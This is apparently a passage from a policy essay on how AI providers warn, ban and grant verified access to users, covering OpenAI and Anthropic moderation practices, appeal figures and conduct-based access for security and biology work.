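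More surprisingly, people who look for sexual images of children may get a warning first. EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* reports that OpenAI may warn or suspend such users and remove them permanently after repeated violations. A warning could make sense for an ambiguous request or a first impulsive one. On Pornhub, most sessions that triggered a warning triggered only one, though some of those users may have gone elsewhere. But OpenAI's help pages also list child exploitation among the reasons for closing an account, so a warning is not guaranteed.

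According to OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation*, the company considers how severe a violation is and whether the user has broken the rules before. A severe violation is a good reason to skip the warning, and a repeated one is evidence that the user is determined, or at least that they learned nothing from the earlier warning.

Warnings also have a drawback similar to that of explanations. They inform careless users that a rule exists, but they also alert determined users that somebody has noticed them. Those users may then move to a model that nobody is monitoring, which lowers f in the formula. A provider investigating an organised fraud might do better to gather evidence quietly and then close all the accounts at once.

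Who receives the warning also matters. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* describes warning users whose prompts seem to break the company's rules. For customers who connect their own software to its models, the warnings depend on the level of violations across the whole account. A business with 50,000 users may get one notice about prompts that a handful of them wrote, and those users learn nothing from it unless the business passes it on.

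Companies publish little that would show whether warnings work. Anthropic (2025) reports that it banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, received 35,000 appeals and reversed about 1,000 bans, or about one in 690. The share of mistaken bans could be much higher, because about 95% of the bans led to no appeal and some of those users may have opened a new account or gone to a competitor instead. The figures also don't cover people who received a warning and stayed.

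*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. A count of bans would add little. It would be more useful for OpenAI to report how many warned users broke the rules again within a fixed period, such as six months, for each kind of violation. Even without a control group, a low figure for privacy mistakes and a high one for fraud would suggest that warnings help careless people more than determined ones.

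### Earned access to AI systems

Some people, such as security researchers, need help that a filter should refuse to almost everyone else. Anthropic's *Safeguards*, an index of its help pages, lists a Cyber Verification Program with its own security requirements, as well as identity checks and exceptions to the company's usage policy. OpenAI is also building for these users. Its safety news page, *Safety*, lists the launch of a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November 2026.

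Verified access resembles earned removal for drivers, but it usually depends on credentials rather than conduct. Checking credentials may be a good way to choose trustworthy people, but it gives nobody a reason to behave better beforehand, and people who are turned away learn only that they lack the right credentials.

A provider could also make access depend on conduct. New users might start with explanations of known software flaws, move on to help with testing software they own after several months without a violation, and get the most powerful tools later. This would give honest users a reason to learn the rules and let the provider see how people use moderately risky tools before giving them very risky ones.

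A clean record is weak evidence against a patient attacker, however. Suppose that one applicant in 1,000 plans an attack, and that 90% of attackers can stay out of trouble for six months, compared with 98% of honest users. About one in 1,090 of those who pass is then an attacker, only slightly below the original rate. An attacker can earn access by asking routine questions, much as a driver can get an ignition interlock removed by leaving the car parked. Just as Maryland expects a minimum number of engine starts, an AI provider could ignore months of recipe requests and count only supervised security work.

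AI access has one advantage over interlock removal, which is that the provider can keep logging what a verified user does and withdraw the access within minutes. This makes it safer to take a chance on someone. But good behaviour under verified access is not a carryover effect, because the user is still under a restraint, though a looser one.

Continued monitoring is most useful when harm builds up gradually or can be repaired. Much security work is like this, since a company can often patch a flaw or cut off an intruder, although some attacks do lasting damage in hours. Monitoring is less reassuring in biology. A vaccine researcher may have good reasons to ask how a virus spreads between people, but if a verified user obtained instructions for making a more dangerous one, closing the account afterwards would not take the knowledge back. Years of harmless questions about cell cultures would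 also be weak evidence of what that person would do with it. For this kind of work, a provider should tie access to a particular project and an institution that supervises it, however good the user's record is.
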